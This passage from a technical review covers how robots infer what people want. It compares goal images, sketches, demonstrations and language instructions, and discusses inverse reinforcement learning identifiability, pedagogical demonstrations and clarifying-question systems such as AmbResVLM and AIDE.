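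A policy can learn this difference from its training data. For example, the researchers left the robot's arm out of the sketches they traced, although the arm was usually in view. Photographs taken from the recordings show everything in view.

RT-Goal-Image did not try to clear the counter, though this reasoning suggests it would. It often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again, and in one attempt it took a blue drink can instead of a blue bag of crisps. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar look of the crowded scene. Some of RT-Sketch's robustness may also come from the variety of its training goals, which included plain sketches, coloured sketches, edge-detected images and ordinary photographs, while RT-Goal-Image trained only on photographs. Training a policy on photographs with random objects erased would help separate the two explanations.

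### Why the can stayed on its side

Both picture policies failed at "place upright". They moved the can or bottle to the right position but didn't turn it. RT-1 stood the can up, but without regard to where it should go. The errors in the table don't reflect the failure to turn the object, because they measure only the position of its centre. RT-Goal-Image mostly failed the task but had the smallest error of the three, 4.18 pixels.

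The picture policies likely had trouble standing cans upright because a goal photograph shows position, orientation and everything else at once, and nothing marks orientation as the point of the task. The word "upright" names it directly. The goal itself was not ambiguous, since the photograph plainly showed a standing can. The training data also contained the movement, because RT-1 learned it from the same recordings. The picture policies could also knock cans over, so they did not ignore orientation altogether.

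A sentence and a picture would therefore complement each other for this task if the person also cares where the can stands. The revised paper reports early demonstrations in which a policy given both a sketch and a sentence could do better than with either alone, especially when an object had to be both moved and turned.

### How ambiguous was the language?

In the last test, RT-Sketch had an error of 4.45 pixels and RT-1 had 8.03. Sundaresan and colleagues conclude that sketches are preferable when language is ambiguous. But their 15 scenarios included three kinds of instruction:

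- "Move apple near orange", with several oranges on the counter.
- "Move left apple near orange", which uses a spatial word that RT-1 had not learned.
- "Complete the rainbow", which names no object and is very unlike RT-1's training sentences.

Only the first kind is clearly ambiguous in the sense used here. A person would have no trouble with "left apple", so RT-1's failure there is a grounding failure. "Complete the rainbow" leaves some details open, but most people would understand it on seeing the coloured objects. The paper describes the last two kinds as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. It reports one average error for all three, so we can't tell how much of the 8.03 pixels was due to ambiguity.

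RT-1's behaviour also suggests that ambiguity was not the main problem. A robot that could follow "move apple near orange" but had to guess among three oranges would finish the movement every time and choose the right orange a third of the time. RT-1 instead often picked up any object the instruction mentioned and got no further. When told to move a bag of crisps to the left, it tried to open a drawer.

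Even in the truly ambiguous scenarios, the sketch policy had an advantage because the sketch showed which orange the researchers meant and the sentence did not. The result confirms that RT-Sketch can use this information, but it does not show how sketches compare with a clear sentence that the robot understands.

A later experiment shows how much a picture can help even when the sentence is clear. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interleave-VLA*, put pictures inside the instruction, so that "Place the blue spoon into the pot" became "Place [picture] into [picture]". They trained one version of the vision-language-action model π0 on each kind of instruction and tested both on objects not seen in training. When a real robot was told to pick up a bean, the text version reached for the right object in 8% of attempts and the picture version in 100%. With a lemon, the rates were 42% and 100%.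 Words like "lemon" are not ambiguous, so the pictures helped mainly with grounding.

The picture version also accepted kinds of picture it had not been trained on, including hand-drawn sketches, cropped screenshots and internet photographs. Across 12 such pictures, the model chose the right object at least 86% of the time and completed the task 49% to 81% of the time. The pictures only identified an object, and the rest of the instruction was still in words.

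### Pictures from somewhere else

A person who can use an internet picture as the goal doesn't have to do the task first. Cui and colleagues tested this with a method called ZeST, which uses an existing network to turn pictures into embeddings and compares them. A photograph of an open microwave in another kitchen differs from the robot's view in almost every way, so the person gives two pictures, one of a closed microwave (G₀) and one of an open one (G₁). The method compares the change between them with the change in the robot's own view since the start:

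score = cos(ψ(Xₜ) − ψ(X₀), ψ(G₁) − ψ(G₀))

Here ψ is the embedding network, X₀ is the robot's first camera image and Xₜ is the current one. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Subtracting the first picture removes much of what the two pictures share, such as the colour of the walls. The pair therefore also helps show which difference matters, which a single goal image can't do.

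Cui and colleagues tested the scores on recordings from a simulated kitchen. For each goal, they took the 25 highest-scoring frames and checked how many showed the completed task. The table gives results with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, for recordings of one task at a time and of all tasks mixed together.

| Form of the goal | One task's recordings | All tasks' recordings |
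|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Internet pictures | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | 0% |

Choosing frames at random would give 11.4% in the first column, so text was no better than chance. "Open the microwave" is clear in a kitchen with one microwave, and the failure was in connecting the words to the images. Results also varied between tasks, with drawings scoring 98% for one cabinet door and 0% for another.

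Drawings did much worse than photographs with Cui and colleagues' ZeST, but about as well with Sundaresan and colleagues' RT-Sketch. The main reason is probably that ZeST used CLIP without further training, whereas RT-Sketch was trained on thousands of sketches of its own surroundings. ZeST was also unsuited to tasks defined by an object's position, which RT-Sketch handled best.

ZeST only scores images. A policy trained on existing recordings, with those scores as rewards and internet pictures as goals, reached 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for behavioural cloning. A computer can also generate a goal image from the robot's current view and a sentence, so the person doesn't have to provide one. However, *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) found that many image editors introduce accidental changes, which build up over tasks with several steps.

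### Drawing on the scene as it is

Users can also avoid doing the task first by drawing on a photograph of the current scene. The drawing usually shows a movement or a place instead of a finished result. In *RT-Trajectory* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), the user draws the path that the robot should follow. Given the same training data, this policy could do a wider range of tasks than policies given sentences or goal images. *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used drawn paths to produce a robot's first training examples, and reached about 96% of the performance of a method that needed a person to operate the robot. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), the model sketches its own plan, and the researchers hope to let people correct the sketches.

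*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a drawing adds. A user photographs a room, draws a route or an area to clean, and can add a few words. The system completed 60.9% of tasks with all inputs, 59.4% without the words, 41.3% without the photograph, and 32.1% without the drawing. The words therefore added little once the system had the photograph and drawing. But Yang and colleagues built the tests around sketches and judged success by the area or route that the sketch implied. The drawing might have added little in tests built around sentences.

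A drawn path shows how the robot should do a task, which a goal image leaves out, but it can also specify more than the user cares about. The robot both finished and stayed close to the line in 48.4% of tasks, where "close" meant within 25 centimetres for mopping a floor. It strayed from the line at some point in about a fifth of the tasks it completed. That could be a serious mistake if the user drew the line to steer the robot around a power strip, but a user who only wanted a clean floor might not notice.

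## Demonstrations: what watching a task leaves open

A demonstration shows how a person does a task as well as the result, so it conveys more than a goal image or a drawn path. But it doesn't show why the person did it that way. A robot repeating the task in the same place can copy the actions without knowing the reason. If someone moves the objects, the robot needs to know what the person was trying to achieve.

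Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for the reward function that it serves. Usually several reward functions fit, and watching for longer does not always narrow them down.

### Three rewards in a five-cell corridor

Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step, an agent can move left, move right or stay. It starts in cell 3, walks to cell 5 and stops there. At least three reward functions fit this behaviour:

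- **End reward:** the agent gets 1 point for every step that ends in cell 5.
- **Distance reward:** each step earns as many points as the agent's new cell is away from cell 1, so cell 4 is worth 3 points and cell 5 is worth 4.
- **Zero reward:** nothing earns any points.

Walking to cell 5 and staying there is the best behaviour under the first two rewards. It is also optimal under the zero reward, because that makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always includes the zero reward. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it only chooses among rewards that fit the behaviour and adds no evidence about what the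 agent wants.

The choice between the two rewards matters once the corridor changes. If a wall closes off cell 5, an agent with the end reward gains nothing by moving, while one with the distance reward still walks to cell 4. The CoinRun agent's training was similarly ambiguous.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward it can get by taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step. Under the end reward, moving right from cell 3 is worth 9 points in total, staying is worth 8.1 and moving left is worth 7.29. The agent therefore moves right 63% of the time. The other two rewards lead to different rates:

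| Reward | Perfect agent | Chance that a noisy agent moves right from cell 3 | Perfect agent with cell 5 closed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Walks to cell 5 and stays | 63% | Any behaviour |
| Distance | Walks to cell 5 and stays | 86% | Walks to cell 4 and stays |
| Zero | Any behaviour | 33% | Any behaviour |

Someone who watched for long enough and knew how noisy the agent was could tell all three apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what unlimited amounts of various kinds of data leave open. They found that the paths of perfect agents leave more open than almost any other kind of data.

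### What noise cannot settle

Some reward functions lead to identical behaviour even in a noisy agent. Take any reward function R and assign an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Then define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential-based shaping. Over a path that starts in s₀, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

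Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

For example, let Φ be the cell number and start with the end reward. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 points, moving to cell 5 earns 1.5, and each step spent in cell 5 earns 0.5. The total for the walk falls from 9 points to 6, a difference of Φ(3) = 3. An agent with the new reward function behaves exactly like one with the end reward, even though the new function seems to reward progress.

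Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. The only other kind of change with this guarantee is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. A robot that confuses a reward with its shaped version will therefore still act correctly. No potential turns the end reward into the distance reward, so a robot that confuses those two can make mistakes.

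Demonstrations also can't show how an action's reward depends on its outcome. Suppose a robot's steps succeed 90% of the time and slip 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.9 per step, as does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for slipping, so both lead to the same behaviour. But on a floor where the robot slips half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 4.5, and a robot that had learned the second reward would seek out slippery floors. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in a new environment, the average learned reward for that action could take any value there. This problem arises only if the reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

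### Watching in more than one environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much of the reward function a noisy agent's behaviour leaves undetermined. They used simpler rewards, with one number for each action in each state. The corridor has five cells and three actions, so the reward function consists of 15 numbers. The probabilities of the three actions in each cell add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour provides only two independent numbers per cell, or 10 in total. The remaining five numbers, one per cell, correspond to how much the agent values being in each cell, including everything it expects to earn later. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is expected future reward.

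A second environment can separate the two. Cao and colleagues proved that watching an agent pursue the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of conditions determines the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour. The conditions can differ in where actions lead or in the discount factor. In the corridor, watching the agent again with a different discount factor is enough.

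Closing off cell 5 is much less informative, reducing the five free numbers only to four. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why some pairs of environments leave this kind of ambiguity. If shaping a reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward function, an observer cannot tell that function from the original by watching the agent in both environments. The wall affects only two actions, moving right from cell 4 and left from cell 5. Any potential that is equal in those two cells therefore changes the rewards in the same way with or without the wall.

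For a robot, this suggests that ten demonstrations in varied kitchens could be more useful than a hundred in one. Skalse and colleagues proved that two data sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. However, most sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

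### Agents that plan badly

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any procedure for choosing actions given a reward. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

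In the corridor, for example, an agent that gets a positive reward for being in cell 5 and always picks the best action walks right. So does an agent that gets a negative reward for being there and always picks the worst action. The two would act the same in every other environment, so varying the environment doesn't help distinguish them. An agent with zero reward everywhere would also walk right if its planner did so whatever the reward.

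Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A planner that ignores the reward may even be simpler than an accurate account of a person's goals and biases. Their argument here is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language.

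They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observation, such as that people mostly try to get what they want. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational. When the task is sorting cups into bins, the learner can safely assume that the demonstrator isn't trying to fail. The problem is more serious in tasks that people do badly in consistent ways, because a learner that expects only random errors will mistake a consistent error for a preference.

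### Showing a task instead of just doing it

A person who knows that a robot is watching can choose a more informative demonstration. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a game in which the person and the robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. They proved that acting as if nobody were watching is not the person's best strategy.

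Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, tested whether people do this in practice. They compared two models. A "doer" chooses actions that lead to a high reward, with some noise, as in the corridor. An observer who assumes that the person is a doer can use Bayes' rule to get P(R | j), the probability of each reward function R given the path j. A "shower" anticipates this and chooses a path that makes the true reward function likely in the observer's eyes:

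P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The higher α is, the more strongly the shower prefers informative paths. The model considers only paths that a doer might plausibly take.

Suppose a grid is three cells wide and two high, with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. A person starts at the bottom middle and wants to reach the left goal. Going left then up takes two steps, and so does going up then left, so someone who only wants to reach the goal has no reason to prefer either route. Someone who also wants to show an observer which goal they are heading for goes left first, because a first step up leads toward both goals.

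In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some, the "doers", were paid for reaching the goal, and others, the "showers", were paid for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one final approach was more informative than the other. Showers used it in an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, and doers in 1.05. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but showers took a zigzag path more often than doers (an average of 0.83 times, compared with 0.26). The researchers suggest that people may have zigzagged to signal that they were heading directly for that goal.

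The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions, or 3 bits of uncertainty. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points. A doer could avoid a colour because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way, and an observer couldn't tell which. Showers had to make the reason clear through their movements alone.

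The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Doers took efficient routes, while showers took detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and moved back and forth between tiles. Showers revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for doers. After first stepping on a coloured tile, showers spent 87% of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82% for doers. The two groups earned about the same number of points, but this game had no penalty for extra steps. Showing would be a greater disadvantage in a task where time matters.

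Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, later explicitly modeled a demonstrator who aims both to do the task and to teach it. For each step, the demonstrator receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus for how much the step increases the observer's belief in the true reward function. The model can therefore represent a person who weighs the reward lost by taking a detour against what the detour teaches.

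### When the learner misreads the demonstration

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths from the second experiment to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that people were just doing the task. It learned rewards closer to the true ones from people showing the task than from people just doing it. Deliberate showing can therefore help even a learner that isn't designed to account for it.

However, the researchers did not let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without this restriction, it might have learned to linger on orange tiles. Suppose someone steps back and forth over an orange tile to show that it is safe. If the algorithm assumes that people act efficiently, a reward for stepping on orange tiles explains the delay better than orange tiles being harmless.

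The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary behaviour as a deliberate signal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is just walking takes each route half the time, while someone who is demonstrating always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects a demonstration will therefore wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden if it sees an ordinary walker on the pavement.

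Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just doing the task, it lowers that probability to 1/3. If it assumes the person is showing it what to do, it lowers the probability to 0. The robot is therefore too cautious in its conclusion if it doesn't realize it is being shown something, and it becomes certain without good reason if it makes the opposite mistake.

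Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is at least as bad in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person shows, and the robot expects showing.
2. The person shows, and the robot expects doing.
3. The person does the task, and the robot expects doing.
4. The person does the task, and the robot expects showing.

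A person demonstrating a task may be showing the robot what to do or simply doing the task, and the robot may expect either. If the person is showing, a robot that expects showing does at least as well as one that expects doing. If the person is simply doing the task, a robot that expects doing does at least as well as one that expects showing. When the robot expects doing, someone who is showing does at least as well as someone who is simply doing the task, because showing, by definition, includes adapting to what the robot expects. The best combination is therefore a person who is showing and a robot that expects it, and the worst is a person who is simply doing the task and a robot that expects showing, though ties are possible.

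They then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected showing did worse with people who were just doing the task than the robot that expected doing did with people who were showing it. The robot that expected showing was also slightly less accurate than the other robot with people who were showing the task, although the difference was not statistically significant. It was more accurate than the other robot with simulated people who followed the showing model exactly.

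People who are showing a robot a task evidently differ from the showing model. Only 70.0% of them fit it better than the doing model, while 89.7% of people who were just doing the task fit the doing model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed the showing model 70% of the time while showing, the accuracy of the robot that expected showing fell to 90%, and the other robot was hardly affected. The robot that expected showing would still have been more accurate, so this explains only part of the result. Giving it a more accurate model of how people move did not help. A model can get better at predicting movement by capturing details unrelated to the reward, and can even become worse at inferring the reward.

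Milli and Dragan suggest that robots should assume people are just doing the task. Their evidence supports this for the coloured tiles. But none of the eight reward functions gave any colour a positive reward, so their test, like the IRL test, could not show whether a robot would mistake a safe tile for a valuable one.

Human observers seem to cope better with both kinds of reading. Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. Paths from people who were showing the task, rather than only doing it, raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5. Telling observers that the person was trying to show them something raised the odds by a factor of 1.14. The researchers found no sign that this information helped less when the person had only been doing the task, though they might have missed a small difference.

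Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, repeated the test with tiles that could make a player jump over dangerous tiles. Observers had to judge whether the jump tiles usually worked or usually failed. Players who were showing how the tiles worked took more risky jumps than players who were just doing the task, and their paths raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.31. Telling observers that a player meant to show them made no difference this time, perhaps because there were only two possible answers instead of eight, which left little for that information to add.

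What children learn from an action can depend on whether they think someone is showing it to them. *Communication in Action* discusses an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), in which an adult placed a magnetic block on some paper clips while tidying up. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paper clips with them if the adult had first said "Look, watch this". Without those words, whether the adult put the block down on purpose or appeared to drop it made no detectable difference. Three-year-olds did not show the same pattern.

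## Language instructions: what speaker and learner must share

A sentence can state a rule directly, whereas a learner has to infer the rule from a demonstration. "Put the cups on the left" applies even to cups the robot has never seen. But the robot must connect "cups" and "left" to the same things the speaker does, and speakers leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

### What instructions leave out

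Instructions often don't settle which object the person means, a problem called referential ambiguity. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* distinguishes three causes. Of the 11,601 ambiguous instructions in its benchmark, 46% have a noun that fits several objects ("the cup" on a table with three cups), 19% have a vague adjective ("the large chair"), and 15% have a direction that depends on where someone is standing ("to the left of"). In the other 20%, the verb is unclear. These shares don't show how common each kind of ambiguity is in normal speech, because a language model wrote many of the instructions to fit the categories.

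People also leave out where things should go. "Pour me some water" doesn't mention a cup. The robot in *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) split such a sentence into a verb and its arguments, found that the destination was missing, and used a language model to pick a likely one from the objects nearby. Instructions can be vague about the action too. "Adjust the pillow" could mean straightening it, moving it or plumping it up.

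Finally, people leave out steps they take for granted. In one test in *TaskGround* (2026), a person planned to make a quick sandwich and "sip some water", and asked the robot to get the area ready. The robot was supposed to wipe the table and the counter and wash the cup. The person hadn't said the cup needed washing. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 planned the wiping but left out washing the cup, while GPT-5 included it.

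A careful speaker can avoid some of these problems. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) simulates a teacher and a learner with three blocks, one plain red, one plain blue and one striped blue. The task is always to put two of them together, and the teacher can mention only one feature of each. "Put the plain block next to the blue one" fits all three possible pairs, while "Put the striped block next to the red one" fits only one.

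The learner mastered the tasks with fewer instructions when the teacher used only sentences that fitted a single pair. It also helped if the learner adjusted its reading of the teacher after each misunderstanding, because it could then pick up habits such as mentioning colours rather than textures. When the teacher chose its sentences this way and the learner made these adjustments, the misunderstandings eventually stopped. But this teacher and learner always saw the same colours and textures, and people and robots may not.

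### Teaching a rule by chat or by play

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested what happens when a teacher can't see what the learner sees. In their online game, the learner moved a robot around the screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The learner saw the shapes and colours but not the values. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while the colour affected how many points were at stake. The most valuable objects were pink circles for half of the players and yellow circles for the rest. (The researchers combined the two versions in their analysis, so "pink circle" stands for both below.)

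The game had ten rounds. In each one, 20 objects lay in four clusters, and the learner had eight seconds, enough time to visit one cluster. After each round, some teachers sent their learner chat messages, which the learner couldn't answer, and others replayed the round while the learner watched. All the teachers could see where the objects were and what they were worth. In both groups, some could also see the learner's display.

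The table shows the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Play | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the values also averaged 59, so chat didn't raise the average score when the teacher couldn't see the shapes and colours. People who could see the values averaged 168. The differences between 98, 100 and 105 are too small to mean much, since scores within each group typically varied by 35 to 52 points.

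The chat messages help explain the result. Words for shapes and colours made up about 24% of teachers' words, not counting common ones like "the", when teachers saw the learner's display, and about 2% when they didn't. Teachers who couldn't see it wrote about positions and numbers instead, as in "top left corner is the best". By the time the learner read this, the round was over and the next one had a different layout. To infer a rule, the learner had to remember what had been in that corner and work out what the good objects had in common.

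Sumers and colleagues also used the learners' choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much the learners valued each colour, shape and combination of the two. Only learners whose teachers chatted and saw the full display gave enough weight to the combination "pink circle".

Play was bad at conveying this combination because it didn't show the reason for each choice. A teacher might collect a pink circle because it is pink, because it is a circle, or because it is both. Leaving a pink triangle behind suggests that pink alone isn't enough. But a teacher who plays well collects every circle in the cluster, so the pink ones don't stand out. The score doesn't help much either, because three circles that earn 18 points could be worth 8, 8 and 2, or 6 each.

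A teacher could have collected just one pink circle to show its value without penalty, because the teachers' own scores didn't count. But most teachers played as well as they could, unlike the people in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment who took detours to show which tiles were safe. In chat, a teacher could remove the ambiguity by writing "pink circle", but only if both people could see which objects were pink and which were circles.

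Many teachers using chat named the most valuable objects straight away but mentioned late, or never, that triangles were worthless. Learners who watched their teachers play had a stronger preference for circles in general, which was a rougher but more complete version of the rule. This difference may be why chat, despite its precision, didn't lead to higher scores than play. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and following them with spoken or written corrections, but their experiment couldn't test this because each pair used only one channel.

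### Harder rules

Three years later, a journal study with the same main title, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied how complicated the rule was. Objects were now blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. Each kind was worth 1 or −1 point, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The easiest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Rules of medium difficulty combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest were more complicated than that. After ten rounds, the learners said which kinds of object they thought were good.

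In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, chat conveyed the rules more accurately than play overall. Accuracy fell in both groups as the rules got harder, but more so with play. Learners who watched their teachers play also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, such as "triangles are good", although this effect was weak.

The second experiment, with 284 pairs, used only the easy and medium rules and hid the objects' features from some teachers. All groups learned the easy rules by the end, but learners whose teachers chatted without seeing the features took longer. With the medium rules, chat worked well only if the teacher could see the features. Teachers who couldn't see them wrote more but conveyed less. One of these teachers reported the value of every object in every round, so the necessary information could be put into words, but doing so took a lot of effort.

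Hiding the features made little difference to teachers who taught by playing. In both cases they mostly tried to get the best score, and did so in 75% of their demonstrations. They found teaching the medium rules easy, while their learners found the game hard. In the chat groups, teachers and learners agreed that the task was easy when both could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't. Teachers who explain a rule have to find it first and then put it in terms the learner can use, while those who demonstrate leave the learner to find it.

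These rules may favour language, because everyday words exist for every feature that mattered. Sumers and colleagues point out that people still teach music, dance and sports by demonstration, even though these fields have large vocabularies. The learners also couldn't ask questions to clarify an unclear message.

### Two networks with no common language

People who take part in such experiments already share a language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tested whether language has an advantage without this head start by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. The teacher network received the number of points each colour and shape was worth, and the student network had to choose the best of three objects. In one version, the teacher could send a message of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary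 of 80. The symbols had no meaning at first, and the networks developed one during 128,000 training games. In the other version, the teacher chose two demonstrations, each showing three objects and which one was best.

In games with new point values, demonstrations worked better than messages when there were three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better with four or more of each. Messages seem to have done worse in the smaller games because there are only 3! × 3! = 36 ways to assign the values. The networks saw 80% of these in training, and their messages worked well for those but not for the rest. With four colours and four shapes there are 576 assignments, and this problem disappeared. The number of possible demonstrations also grew from 84 to 560, and two of them covered less of what the student needed to know.

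Messages also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher had little experience. When teachers had trained on only 5% of the assignments, students who received demonstrations performed at chance, while students who received messages still did well above chance. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages. Two messages can carry at most one bit, so the teacher must have grouped many assignments under the same message instead of listing the values. In another run with more training data, one message went with games where red, blue, squares and circles tended to be valuable.

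Yu, Goodman and Mu conclude that language can be better for harder tasks even if the teacher and student share no conventions at the start. But their networks shared a list of colours and shapes and trained together for a long time, and both lost points for every misunderstanding. A person giving a robot an instruction for the first time has not trained with it in this way.

### A robot that asks

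A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to get everything from the first sentence. The system that Chisari and colleagues built for this, AmbResVLM, is based on Molmo, a vision-language model that can point to objects in pictures. It works in these steps:

1. It lists the objects that the instruction mentions.
2. It decides from the camera image whether the instruction is ambiguous, and gives a reason.
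3. If so, it asks the user a question.
4. It uses the answer to update the list and marks each object's position in the image.

A separate policy then moves the arm. It learned the task from five demonstrations as positions relative to the objects, so it can put a different cup on the tray if it knows where that cup is. To adapt Molmo for its role, the researchers collected two sets of 800 pairs of images and instructions, one from a simulation and one from a real office and kitchen. They trained it on half of each set and tested it on the other half.

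The robot had three tasks: putting a cup on a tray, a bowl next to a mug, and bread on a baking tray. It made 20 attempts at each task in each of four situations, 240 in total. The table compares AmbResVLM with a baseline that found objects by how much they looked like those in the demonstrations. The success rates are averages over the three tasks.

| Situation | Baseline | AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
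| All objects different | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Extra objects of the same colour | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Extra objects of the same kind, but the user wants the original one | 76.7% | 95.0% |
| Extra objects of the same kind, and the user wants one of those | 10.0% | 96.7% |
| All situations | 69.6% | 97.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the case where the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup instead of the blue one. The baseline could not be told this and usually went for the blue cup. In the other three situations, the baseline succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% for AmbResVLM. The experiment therefore shows that letting the user say which object they want is very useful, but it gives less evidence about whether the robot knew when to ask.

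Chisari and colleagues separately tested how well AmbResVLM detects ambiguity, and the results were poor. In the real-world images, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. Half of the instructions in the dataset were ambiguous, and if the same was true of the test half, it must also have flagged about 85% of the clear ones. In the simulation, it flagged 97% of the ambiguous instructions and about 90% of the clear ones. Asking every time would have done about as well. The 97.1% in the robot experiment doesn't reflect this problem, because a needless question doesn't make an attempt fail.

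Other models have also had trouble telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* tested ten models from 2023 to 2025 that take video or three-dimensional scenes as input. Without special training, they classified 48% to 64% of instructions correctly, while answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 52.5%. Some judged almost every instruction clear, and one called most of the clear instructions ambiguous. Training on the benchmark raised the scores to between 77% and 83%. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance still tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands.

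### A robot that infers the purpose

A robot can try to work out what the person needs instead of asking. AIDE, the system described in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), looks for a cup or a drink when told "I am thirsty" and for a hammer when told "I want to crack walnuts".

AIDE has a slow part and a fast part. In the slow part, GPT-5 reads the instruction and names a suitable tool, and other networks find it in the camera image and separate the part to hold from the part that does the work. The fast part compares the new instruction with stored examples by their affordances, meaning what a tool's physical properties allow someone to do with it. Instructions and tools each get scores on 19 such properties, so a new instruction about cutting ends up close to stored examples that involve knives. This comparison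 lets AIDE update its choice about ten times a second as the robot moves. If no suitable tool is in view, AIDE searches a likely place, such as the fridge for a cold drink.

In a test on 400 pairs of instructions and pictures, AIDE chose a suitable tool and the right parts of it in 83% of computer-generated scenes and 88% of real ones, compared with 30% and 34% for GPT-5 alone. When the tool wasn't detectable in the picture, AIDE succeeded 64% to 65% of the time. On a real robot, it identified the right target in at least 96% of camera frames for each of six instructions.

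These figures aren't comparable with those for AmbResVLM, because the two systems deal with different kinds of vagueness. Someone who says "I am thirsty" may be happy with any drink. If so, the instruction isn't ambiguous by Kobalczyk and colleagues' definition, and the difficulty is knowing what drinks and cups are for. But if there are two cups on the table and the person wants the yellow one, knowing what cups are for doesn't help the system choose between them. AIDE's tests couldn't detect this kind of mistake, because three evaluators voted on whether each choice was acceptable and no user had a particular cup in mind.

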